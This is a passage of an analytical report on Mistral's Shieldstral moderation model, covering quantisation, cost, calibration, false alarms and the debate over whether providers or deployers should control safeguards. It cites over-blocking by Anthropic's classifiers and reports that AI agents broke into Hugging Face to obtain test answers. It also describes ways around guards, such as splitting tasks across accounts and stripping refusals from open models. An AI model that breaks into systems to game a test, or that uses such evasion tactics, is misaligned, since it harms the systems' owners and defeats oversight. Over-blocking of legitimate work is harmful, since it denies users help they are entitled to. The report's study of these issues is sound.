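| sahilchachra, 8-bit | 4.5 GB | Yes | 0 of 7 changed |
| sahilchachra, 4-bit | 2.8 GB | Yes | 1 of 7 changed |
| litert-community, 4-bit | 2.4 GB | Only in a 2.8 GB version | 4 or 5 of 200 changed |
| Montevive, 4-bit | 2.95 GB | No | F1 in English down 1.1 points |
| Metabaron6, 4-bit | 2.15 GB | With a separate 0.85 GB file | Not reported |

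Running the guard takes more memory than its file size suggests. On a Mac, memory use peaks at about 4.0 GB for the 4-bit version and, according to sahilchachra's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B-INT8*, at 5.7 GB for the 8-bit version. Either should fit on an ordinary laptop.

The developers who made the 4-bit versions warn that rounding can change borderline verdicts. In sahilchachra's test, rounding changed the verdict on whether a photograph showed an outdoor landscape, lowering the score from 0.59 to 0.50. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B MLX 4bit*, another Mac version, gives a similar warning and advises deployers to test it on their own moderation benchmark first.

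The phone version's test is more informative because it used 200 texts, half of them harmful. The 4-bit model's F1 was 86.2% on a GPU, compared with 85.0% for the original, a difference of a few texts. Verdicts changed only on texts that were borderline for the original. Quantisation therefore seems to add noise without making the guard consistently stricter or more lenient.

The noise does more damage where the model is often undecided. Montevive found on 450 test prompts that quantisation lowered F1 by 0.3 points in Catalan, 1.1 in English and 3.3 in Basque, where the original model scored only 40%. Mistral lists neither Catalan nor Basque as a supported language. Deployers whose users write in a language the model handles poorly should test the compressed version itself, because results for the original will overstate its performance.

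Changing the hardware can move the score more than changing the number of bits per weight. When litert-community ran the same 8-bit weights on a CPU and on a GPU, the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits differed by 1.2 on average. A shift of that size would change a score of 0.50 to 0.77 or 0.23. Deployers should therefore choose the threshold on the type of machine that will run the guard.

Image handling can also fail without an error message. sahilchachra found that the Mac versions accept a picture in LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, but the picture never reaches the model, so the verdict is the same whatever the picture shows. A deployer can catch this fault by submitting the same question with two very different pictures. The phone version stretches every picture into a square. On 100 test images, stretching lowered the original model's F1 by 8.5 points, compared with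 3.0 points when the developers padded the edges instead.

### Counting the calls

Mistral advises asking one question per policy, so a deployer with ten policies who checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply needs twenty passes through the model for each exchange. One broad question covering all ten policies needs only two. If the broad question flags 5% of messages and the deployer asks the ten specific questions only about those, the average is three passes per exchange.

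Twenty passes can be fast on a GPU. Oblakov and colleagues measured a median of 14.7 milliseconds for a single request. At that speed, asking ten questions in a row would delay the chatbot's start by about 0.15 seconds and the delivery of its finished reply by another 0.15 seconds. Sending all ten questions at once would shorten the wait but would not reduce the amount of computation.

vLLM can save some of that computing by reusing stored results. A token's keys and values depend only on the tokens before it, so two requests that begin with the same text can share the stored numbers up to the first difference. Shieldstral's input always runs in the same order: system message, Instruct, Query, Document. If a deployer applies one policy to many messages, everything before the Document is identical and the program has to process it only once. With 1,500 tokens of instructions and a 50-token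 message, each new check processes about 50 tokens instead of 1,550.

Even if all ten policy texts are cached, checking one document under ten policies means processing the document ten times, because the requests differ at the Query, which comes before the Document. For a 400-token message, that is 4,000 tokens. Putting the Document first would let the requests share it, but Mistral trained the model with the Query first, so a deployer would have to test whether it still answers correctly in the other order.

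In *How much can two NVIDIA L4s serve*, Richard found that two L4 GPUs running vLLM handled 13.0 requests per second when the requests began with the same long text, and 6.7 when they had nothing in common. The cost per million tokens was $0.069 in the first case and $0.127 in the second. These figures come from a service that generates text, so the ratio between the two cases is a better guide to Shieldstral than the prices.

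Suppose Shieldstral cost $0.127 per million tokens and each check took 550 tokens. Twenty checks per exchange would cost about $1.40 per thousand exchanges, and two would cost $0.14. Most products could afford either, but the per-token price depends on keeping the GPU busy, and a company with little traffic also pays for the hours its GPU sits idle.

The guard is much slower without a GPU. Metabaron6 reports that the 4-bit version generates 187 tokens per second on a GPU and 22 on a CPU. That test measured the speed of generating text, but Shieldstral generates only one token and spends nearly all its time processing its input.

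In tests, an iPhone 17 Pro took about 1.8 seconds to judge a 95-token input, including the policy, and read about 56 tokens per second. At that rate, a 550-token check would take nearly ten seconds. A score takes twice as long as a plain "yes" or "no" because the phone software has to process the input once for each answer. An image took 10 to 12 seconds on the first run. The phone is fast enough to check a short post before a user publishes it, but too slow for most live chats.

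### Shieldstral or Mistral's free hosted service

Mistral's hosted classifier, Moderation 2, is free and needs no hardware, so a deployer should have a reason to run Shieldstral instead.

| | Shieldstral | Moderation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the messages go | The deployer's own machine | Mistral's servers |
| Price | Hardware and staff time | Free |
| Images | Yes | No |
| Policies | Any yes-or-no question | Eleven fixed categories |
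| Scores per request | One | One for each category |
| Longest input | 32,000 tokens recommended | 128,000 tokens |
| Who decides on updates | The deployer | Mistral |

Privacy is a strong reason to run the guard locally only if the chatbot runs locally too. With a hosted chatbot, every message the guard passes still leaves the premises, and only the blocked ones stay on site. A hospital that runs both models on its own servers keeps all its messages in-house.

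A downloaded copy of Shieldstral does not change unless the deployer changes it. Mistral says it intends to keep improving the model behind its hosted service, but warns that policies based on the model's scores can require recalibration. A deployer who sets a threshold of 0.3 for some category on the hosted service may find that a score of 0.3 means something different a few months later.

Nobody but the deployer improves a self-hosted copy of Shieldstral. If users invent a new way to disguise threats, the deployer has to notice and either rewrite the question given to the model or retrain it. The deployer also has to keep vLLM up to date, watch for crashes and provide spare capacity for busy hours. Mistral's documentation still lists Shieldstral as a public preview, so a later version may well replace it, and anyone who switches will have to repeat the threshold tests.

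Baseten, a company that hosts models, runs Shieldstral for its customers (*Mistral Shieldstral 1.0 3B*). They can write their own policies without owning a GPU, but their messages go to Baseten.

The hosted service is probably the better choice for a text-only product whose rules match the eleven categories. Shieldstral is worth the upkeep for a company that moderates images, has rules outside those categories, or cannot send its users' messages to another firm.

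### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A deployer can read a calibrated score as a probability. Researchers usually test calibration with a calibration curve. They sort documents into groups by score and plot each group's average score against its actual share of violations. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points fall on a diagonal line.

Mistral's announcement calls Shieldstral's score calibrated, but *Shieldstral* includes no calibration curve. The paper mainly uses the term for decision boundaries that match each training dataset's strictness, which is a different property. The claim is plausible for content like the training data, because the training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. But the researchers also duplicated "yes" samples and merged the weights of three models, and either step could have shifted the scores.

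Even a calibrated score depends on how common violations are. Suppose the score is calibrated on a test set in which half the documents are violations. A document that scores 0.9 then has odds of 9 to 1 of being a violation. If only 1% of a deployer's messages are violations, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, and the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99. Only about one in twelve messages with that score would be a violation. This calculation assumes that the proportion of violations has changed but the kinds of violations and harmless messages have not.

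With a score calibrated on its own traffic, a deployer could calculate the threshold from the costs of the two mistakes:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed violation)

One product can need several thresholds. If missing a suicide threat is nine times as bad as wrongly flagging a message, the threshold should be 0.1. If wrongly blocking a customer is as bad as missing an insult, it should be 0.5.

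Developers often don't tune the threshold for their own application. For example, the sample chatbot in a workshop from Quarkus, a Java framework, blocks suspected attacks that score above an "arbitrary threshold of 0.7". Mistral's threshold of 0.5 for Shieldstral is a sensible default for comparing models on benchmarks, but it isn't adjusted for how serious mistakes are for a particular deployer.

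### False alarms when violations are rare

Mistral's validation results show how much the mix of messages matters. On the set of narrow policies, the final model had 86.1% accuracy, 92.0% precision and 85.7% recall. These figures imply that it flagged about 13% of the items it should have passed.

Let v be the share of items that were violations. The model caught 0.857v and missed 0.143v. Since 8% of its flags were wrong, false alarms made up 0.857v × 0.08 ÷ 0.92, or 0.0745v. The missed violations and the false alarms together account for all the errors, which were 13.9% of the items:

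0.143v + 0.0745v = 0.139

This gives a v of about 0.64. At that value, 36% of items were not violations and false alarms were about 4.8% of all items, so the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-violating items. The base model's accuracy on the same set implies a v of 0.62, which would make the false-alarm rate among non-violating items about 12%.

If a deployer checks 100,000 messages and 1% are violations, 1,000 messages are violations and 99,000 are harmless. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the guard catches 857 of the violations but also flags about 13,000 harmless messages. Only 6% of its flags are correct, compared with 92% on the validation set.

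This is too pessimistic for most products, because the validation items that should have passed were deliberately easy to mistake for harmful ones, and most ordinary messages are not. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it raises 990 false alarms, and 46% of its flags are correct.

| False-alarm rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
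| 13% (Mistral's confusable items) | 857 | About 13,000 | 6% |
| 4% | 857 | 3,960 | 18% |
| 1% | 857 | 990 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 857 | 99 | 90% |

The 4% row matches the rate that Oblakov and colleagues found for harmless requests in plain Russian. A broad question can lead to many more false flags. When litert-community asked only whether content was unsafe, with the categories listed in the Instruct field, recall was about 96% and precision about 78% on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The guard wrongly flagged about 27 of the harmless ones. The texts came from a public benchmark, and everyday messages are probably easier to classify.

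Asking more questions about each message increases false alarms. If each of ten questions wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and the mistakes are independent, together they will wrongly flag about 9.6%. In practice the total will be lower because the mistakes will overlap. For example, an angry but harmless message may trigger the questions about threats, harassment and hate speech. The total will still be higher than for any single question, so a deployer with many policies needs a stricter threshold for each.

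These rates determine how many moderators a deployer needs. If a moderator takes 30 seconds per flagged message, every 100,000 messages require about 15 hours of review in the 1% case and about 115 hours in the 13% case.

### A worked deployment

Eisele's demonstration, BoundaryDesk, runs Shieldstral locally through vLLM and sends accepted requests to a Mistral chat model over the internet. The thresholds and the text of both policies are in configuration files, so an operator can change them without editing the Java code.

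BoundaryDesk also has an endpoint that returns the raw score, so the developer can test thresholds on examples. Eisele includes a small evaluation set for the real model, and tests that need no GPU and always give the same result. The GPU-free tests check that the surrounding code blocks what it should, but they don't measure whether the guard's judgments are right.

A small evaluation set is enough to reveal a badly worded question but not to establish a low false-alarm rate. If a guard flags none of 300 harmless messages, the deployer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

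If 1% of messages are violations, a deployer would have to label 10,000 random messages to find 100 violations. It is quicker to gather known violations from user reports and harmless messages from a random sample. The deployer can then measure recall on the violations and the false-alarm rate on the harmless messages, and use both to calculate precision for the share of violations in real traffic. The deployer should also set aside some examples to test the threshold after choosing it, since a threshold tends to look best on the data used to pick it.

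AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends starting in monitor mode, on chats that include grey areas and risks spread over several sentences. It also advises checking that no part of the application can call the chatbot without going through the guard. A background task that did so would not appear in the guard's logs.

The deployer must also decide what happens when the guard fails. Letting messages through leaves the chatbot unprotected during an outage, while blocking them takes the chatbot down. Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* recommends blocking for safety-critical guards. Mistral's hosted guardrails and BoundaryDesk both make this configurable. The right choice can differ within one company, since a children's chat should stop when its guard fails, but an internal tool that screens for off-topic questions can carry on.

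BoundaryDesk waits up to 60 seconds for Shieldstral by default. A normal check takes a fraction of a second on a GPU, so a limit of a second or two would be better for live chat, where users would otherwise wait up to a minute when something goes wrong.

Another failure looks like a normal result. Mistral's sample code searches for "yes" and "no" among the 20 most likely tokens. If it finds neither, it gives both the same default value, which produces a score of 0.5. The code flags only scores above 0.5, so the message passes. This should be very rare with a properly formatted request, but a formatting mistake could cause it for every message. A deployer can avoid this by handling a missing answer the same way as an outage.

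Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI* recommends human review instead of an automatic decision for scores in the uncertain middle range. The width of that range should depend on how many messages the moderators can handle. In a live chat, users can't wait for a moderator, so the software has to hold or release these messages immediately and leave the review for later.

The moderators' decisions then become new labelled examples for adjusting the threshold. But if they review only flagged messages, the deployer will learn about false alarms and not missed violations. Moderators should also read a random sample of the messages that the guard passed, weighted towards scores just below the threshold, where missed violations are most likely.

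## Who is better placed to decide what gets blocked

Whoever deploys Shieldstral decides what it blocks. Mistral's founders think deployers should decide because harm depends on context, deployers know the context, and only someone who holds the weights has real control. Two events in the summer of 2026 are relevant to these claims: an Anthropic model's false alarms and a break-in at Hugging Face, the site for sharing models.

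### The false alarms of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main American rivals, launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers check every request and block those that appear to concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

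Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model before its release and recorded a switch to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. The rate was 9% on two tests of knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience, but only 2% on a benchmark of realistic work tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another testing company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These safeguards could therefore make the model almost unusable for a virologist, even if an accountant might barely notice them.

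The 8 to 9% counts every rerouted task, including any that Anthropic meant to block, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The evidence of outright mistakes is more anecdotal. The Decoder reported that a medical physicist found Fable 5 unusable because his work often includes the word "nuclear", and that the system flagged other users' MRI analysis as bioterrorism. The classifiers also scan files and search results, so they can block a request because of something the user never typed.

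Anthropic says it accepted many of these false alarms deliberately. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it blocked almost everything in biology because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

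Anthropic has since narrowed the biology block. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, and in August it reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches. Cybersecurity blocking became broader for a time, because a classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Artificial Analysis found that the weaker models produced about 4% of the output tokens in its tests. That share is not directly comparable to 8% of tasks, but Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong safeguards in both fields.

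The physicist's case supports the first premise, since "nuclear" is an ordinary word in a hospital's imaging department. The second premise is harder to judge. Anthropic knew that it would block harmless requests and thought the tradeoff worthwhile. If it considered missing a dangerous request 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, then under the threshold formula for a calibrated score, it should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

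A deployer would probably choose a higher threshold for blocking, partly because it knows its users better. It also loses time and customers with every false alarm, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a biological attack. Anthropic has the opposite bias because its users bear much of the burden of its caution. It even charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model answers, and says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

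### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's infrastructure. Investigators first tried to use hosted commercial models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

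The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company's systems. The first disclosure did not name the hosted models. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

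On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking skills with reduced refusals and without the classifiers it uses in its products, and the models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face, however, could not get another provider to relax its safeguards for the investigation.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya concluded in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that vendors' safeguards "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". The intrusion is weak evidence for the second half of that claim because OpenAI had turned off its production classifiers, so the episode cannot show whether they would have stopped the attack.

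It supports the first two premises much better. Investigators sent, as evidence, commands that would have been part of an attack if a hacker had sent them. Hugging Face knew the commands were evidence, but the classifiers had no reliable way to distinguish them from an attack.

The third premise has less support. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models' cybersecurity skills. If Hugging Face had already had such approval from a provider, it might not have needed a model on its own machines. But a company under attack has no time to apply. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

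Shieldstral would not have helped the investigators, because a deployer's own guard cannot unblock what the provider blocks. Hugging Face needed the weights of a capable general model.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, to develop and share open tools for securing software and AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported that NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM, Meta and more than a dozen other companies had published a letter the week before the launch asking policymakers not to ban open-weight models. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cited the intrusion as proof that defenders need advanced AI they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. It also said that the world needs both closed and open models.

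The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 launch-day members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir and Hugging Face. Mistral is not among them, but it is on NVIDIA's longer list of more than 100 names. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join at the launch, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, and are not on NVIDIA's list either.

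Some members made stronger claims about the intrusion than Hugging Face did. The Linux Foundation wrote that the defenders could analyse the attack and fix the problem only because they had open models. In its own account, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the log, but does not say that the hosted models' refusals kept anyone from closing the security hole or removing the attacker. Members also have commercial reasons to promote self-hosting, most obviously NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

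Mistral released Shieldstral eight days after the alliance's launch. In its announcement, NVIDIA lists guardrails among the parts of an AI system that need securing and describes what several members are contributing, such as Microsoft's scanner for software bugs and Hugging Face's safe file format for model weights. Shieldstral is not one of these contributions. It suits the alliance's aims because it is free and anyone can inspect it, but it moderates content, whereas the alliance was founded on a need for models that can investigate attacks.

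### The case for central safeguards

A provider can see misuse that no single customer could detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough.

An attacker could split a job into 40 harmless-looking requests and send them through stolen accounts at eight companies, so that each company sees only five. A guard that scores one document at a time, as Shieldstral does, may find nothing wrong with any of them, but a provider that compares traffic across accounts might notice the pattern. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen customer credentials. In those cases the deployer is also a victim, and knowing its usual customers does not help much.

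Providers can also repair a safeguard for everyone at once. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and no deployer had to install anything.

If repair is impossible, the provider can suspend a customer or withdraw the model. Mishcon de Reya, otherwise sympathetic to open models, accepts that nobody can revoke a download or limit how fast a model runs on someone else's hardware.

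The last part of the case is that a deployer may be unable to judge some dangers. Anthropic points out that legitimate medical research can look much like weapons work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers exploit this resemblance to disguise their work.

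Deciding what to block requires knowing how much a model adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere, and that takes extensive testing of the model. Anthropic says its assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help. It tested the model's safeguards through an outside bug bounty, with more than 1,000 hours of attempts to break them. A hospital's own doctors may understand the biology better than Anthropic's staff, but few hospitals could do similar testing.

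Anthropic is describing its own product here, and has as much interest in its argument as Mistral has in the opposite one. Still, the point about patterns across accounts is hard to rebut, because only the provider can see traffic from many companies, however competent and honest the deployers are. Anthropic can learn a lot about cyberattacks from that traffic, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular game should allow swearing.

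Providers' central rules go beyond catastrophic harms. Fable 5 also blocks distillation and some technical work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic argues that distillation could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards, which is plausible, but the rule also protects the company from competitors. The limits on AI development were at first invisible to users, so deployers who did not know about them could not contest them or work around them. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limits visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

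### Writing a policy and switching a safeguard off

The dispute between Mistral and the closed providers conflates the power to write the policy with the power to disable the safeguard that enforces it. A deployer can have either power without the other.

| Arrangement | Who writes the policy | Who can switch the check off |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's classifiers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Mistral's hosted guardrails | Mistral | The deployer |
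| A mandatory check with the customer's own rules (hypothetical) | The deployer | The provider |
| Shieldstral on the deployer's own server | The deployer | The deployer |

A provider could require every children's product to run a guard but let each company write the rules for its own audience. This would be the reverse of Mistral's hosted guardrails.

If harm depends on context, deployers need to be able to write their own rules, but they don't need the model's weights to do so. An adaptive guard can take its policy from a customer as easily as from the server's owner. Baseten's hosted copy of Shieldstral already accepts customers' policies, a service Baseten could offer because Mistral had published the weights.

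A hosted provider can also run two checks on each message, one with the customer's policy and one with its own. The customer could then block whatever it liked, but could permit only what the provider's check let through. That would not have helped the physicist, because Anthropic's own classifiers blocked his requests. The central rule covered too much, and only Anthropic could change it.

Some settings that appear to turn off blocking only change what happens after a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how users can turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model. With this turned off, the classifier still blocks the request, and the conversation pauses until the user edits the message or sends it to another model.

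Anthropic lifts some safeguards for organisations it has vetted. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with the safeguards removed in some areas, and by November organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to its successor, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An approved organisation gets much of the benefit described in the third premise without holding any weights, but only as long as Anthropic agrees.

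### What the weights add

Mistral's best reply is that having permission is different from having control. In 2026, Mensch complained about the data closed providers keep and the leverage they gain over customers, and the history of Fable 5 lends some support to both complaints.

Anthropic at first required all traffic on Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days. It said it would not train models on the data and would delete nearly all of it afterwards, but many customers in regulated industries found the requirement hard to accept. In September it announced that customers can instead keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and have their own staff review anything Anthropic's automated monitoring flags. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

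This answers much of the complaint about recording, since the customer can keep the data and decide what to do about a flag. But Anthropic still runs the detection, so a company that objects to any outside monitoring would still need its own model.

The risk of losing service is a stronger argument for open weights. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, whereas a model they had downloaded would have kept running.

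The argument applies more to the chatbot's weights than to the guard's. A company that ran Shieldstral on its own server and used Fable 5 as its chatbot would have had no chatbot during those weeks, even though its guard still worked.

Avoiding lock-in is a weaker reason to hold a guard's weights. The Linux Foundation argues that organisations do not want to depend on a single provider or lose the capabilities they have built up. That is a serious worry for a company that has fine-tuned a model or built its products around one. A moderation policy written in plain language is much easier to move. The deployer can give the same questions to another adaptive guard, although it would have to retest the wording and reset the thresholds.

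### A hospital, a security laboratory and a children's game

Suppose three organisations build products on the same hosted model. A hospital uses it to help clinicians and answer patients' questions, a security laboratory uses it to study attacks, and a game company uses it to voice characters who talk to children.

| Organisation | Rules it should be free to set | Limits the provider might lift after vetting |
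|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Frank discussion of drugs, sexual health and self-harm; whether patients may receive advice on doses | Virology and toxicology, for a named research team |
| Security laboratory | Which projects and clients its staff may discuss; how to handle stolen data found in logs | Analysing malware and reproducing attacks on systems it has permission to test |
| Children's game | Bans on insults, romance, frightening scenes and discussion of other games | None that the game needs |

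The rules in the middle column mostly affect each organisation's own users and staff, whom it knows far more about than the provider does. If the hospital sets a bad rule on doses, its patients may suffer, but the hospital is also the one that can notice and correct the mistake. The founders' first two premises hold for these rules.

The limits in the last column depend on facts that the provider can check once, such as whether the laboratory is a real business with permission to test its clients' systems. The provider should be able to lift one limit without lifting the rest. Anthropic planned to do this in its programme for biologists, removing the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeping the cybersecurity ones. Mishcon de Reya favours the same general approach, tiered access with accountability, over a choice between unrestricted local models and closed services that can change without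 notice.

None of the three should be able to remove the bans on helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people and on sexual material involving children. None of them needs such content for its work, the victims would mostly be people outside the organisation, and nobody could undo the harm. The game company should also not be able to drop rules that protect players from the company itself, such as a ban on characters coaxing personal details out of children. It knows its players very well, but its interests may conflict with theirs on these rules.

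Much depends on how broadly the provider words the rules that nobody can remove. A doctor treating someone exposed to a nerve agent needs to know the symptoms and antidotes, but not how to make the agent. The doctor can still get that information if the rule bans only help with production, but not if it bans the whole subject. At launch, Fable 5 came close to banning the whole subject. Since August it has let through far more clinical questions, but it still sends toxicology questions to a weaker model.

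The provider has a reason to resist narrowly worded rules. Anthropic explains that many tricks for getting past a classifier work only slightly, so under a broad rule they let through requests that were probably harmless anyway, whereas under a narrow rule the same trick might let through something dangerous. A sensible compromise is to apply the broad rule to the public and a narrower one to hospitals that the provider has verified. This depends heavily on verification, which will be easier for a large teaching hospital than for a rural clinic.

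It also leaves open who writes the list of rules that nobody can remove. Anthropic's limits on AI development are a reason not to leave the list entirely to providers, and Mishcon de Reya similarly thinks AI laboratories should not set safety-testing thresholds alone. A provider can enforce the list on a hosted model, whoever writes it and whatever policies customers add. But if the hospital, the laboratory and the game company each download the weights, as they could with Mistral Large 4, each can remove any rule on the list.

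## What a safeguard held by the deployer cannot prevent

The founders hold that deployers are responsible for safe use (their fourth premise) and that the provider has a duty to supply good tools (their fifth). If that is the provider's only duty, safety depends on whether deployers use the tools.

### Careful, careless and hostile deployers

Careful deployers, who want a safe product and will work to make one, build systems like Eisele's BoundaryDesk, which checks both messages and replies. Shieldstral helps them despite its weaknesses with disguised text and some languages, because they will test for those weaknesses.

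A careless deployer means no harm but does no further safety work once the product runs. Shieldstral is a separate download that needs hardware, a written policy and a threshold, so a company that never sets it up gets no protection from it. A hostile deployer, such as a fraud ring, wants the harmful output and has no reason to install a safeguard.

Suppose a careful, a careless and a hostile deployer each run the same open-weight chatbot, trained to refuse 95% of harmful requests, and each receive 1,000 such requests. The careful deployer's chatbot answers 50, and a guard that catches 80% of those lets 10 through. The careless deployer has no guard, so all 50 get through. The hostile deployer has no guard and has also removed the trained refusals, so the chatbot answers nearly all 1,000.

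A guard helps careless deployers only if it is on by default. *Mistral Large (2407)*, a page in Microsoft's Azure AI catalogue for an older Mistral model, describes Microsoft filters that check prompts and replies unless the customer changes the settings. According to the same page, Mistral had not supplied any safety evaluations, which a careful deployer would want to read.

A default guard also needs a default policy. Shieldstral's main advantage is that deployers can write their own rules, but this doesn't help a company that writes none. A fixed list of common harms may well be better for careless deployers.

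Deployers can weaken a chatbot's safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change. A separate guard is useful because fine-tuning the chatbot does not alter the guard's weights. A deployer could also run the same harmful prompts through the chatbot before and after fine-tuning and use Shieldstral to count the refusals.

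| Safeguard | Careful deployer | Careless deployer | Hostile deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard as a separate download | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Guard on by default, but removable | Helps | Helps | No effect |
| Refusals trained into an open model | Help, but may block legitimate work | Help, unless fine-tuning weakens them | Little effect |
| Hosted model with the provider's own checks | Helps, but may block legitimate work | Helps | Provider can block requests or close the account |

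Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many deployers run a guard model, so the size of the careless group is unknown. Download figures for Shieldstral would be a poor substitute, because a company can check millions of messages with a single download, and an automated test system can download the model every day without checking any messages.

### Altered models and published guards

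Open models with their safeguards removed are widely available online. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of such versions on Hugging Face, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They add that making one takes little expertise or money. A hostile deployer can usually download one that someone else has already made.

The altered models show that a provider cannot rely on trained refusals to stop someone determined to remove them. The number of these models does not measure harm, since some people want them for fiction or security research, or are tired of pointless refusals. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models.

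Licences do not solve this problem either. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

Publishing a guard's weights creates a smaller risk. Attackers can study its mistakes in private, whereas a company that hosts a guard might notice someone repeatedly testing it. Defenders can study the weights too, and outside researchers have already used them to find weaknesses in Shieldstral that Mistral had not measured. Deployers can make attacks harder by keeping their policy wording and thresholds private.

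Providers also differ in how much safety training they do before release. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety products, reported on two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which take images as well as text. Enkrypt found the models 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text that could aid child sexual exploitation. About two-thirds of Enkrypt's harmful prompts succeeded. Mistral responded that it had zero tolerance on child safety and would examine the findings.

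Enkrypt profits when companies worry about unsafe models. It also wrote its prompts to defeat safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer harmful answers. The comparison with the two rivals is harder to dismiss, because it shows stronger safeguards were possible at the time. A careless deployer who chose Pixtral would have started with less protection than one who chose either rival.

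### Mistral Large 4

In October 2026, Mistral applied its open-weights approach to a much more powerful model, Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them at a time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a compressed version runs on four high-end NVIDIA GPUs. Most hobbyists don't own that many, but a company or a criminal group could rent them.

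From 6 October, the public could use a preview of the model through Mistral's API. Security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested the same model with what Mistral called "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". On 29 October, Mistral published the weights for everyone.

For those 23 days, Mistral gave trusted organisations fuller access than the public, much as the closed providers it criticises do. It also kept training the model, whose score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% at the preview to 41% at release. Tests that partners ran in early October may therefore provide little evidence about the dangers of the model that anyone could download at the end of the month.

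Mistral's main reason for opening the weights was continuity. *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes Lample's warning that a model companies use to protect themselves "might disappear one day, or might be too limited". Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) that business continuity was the top request from customers in regulated industries. As he also noted, nobody can cut off access once the weights are public, so nobody can cut off a hostile deployer either.

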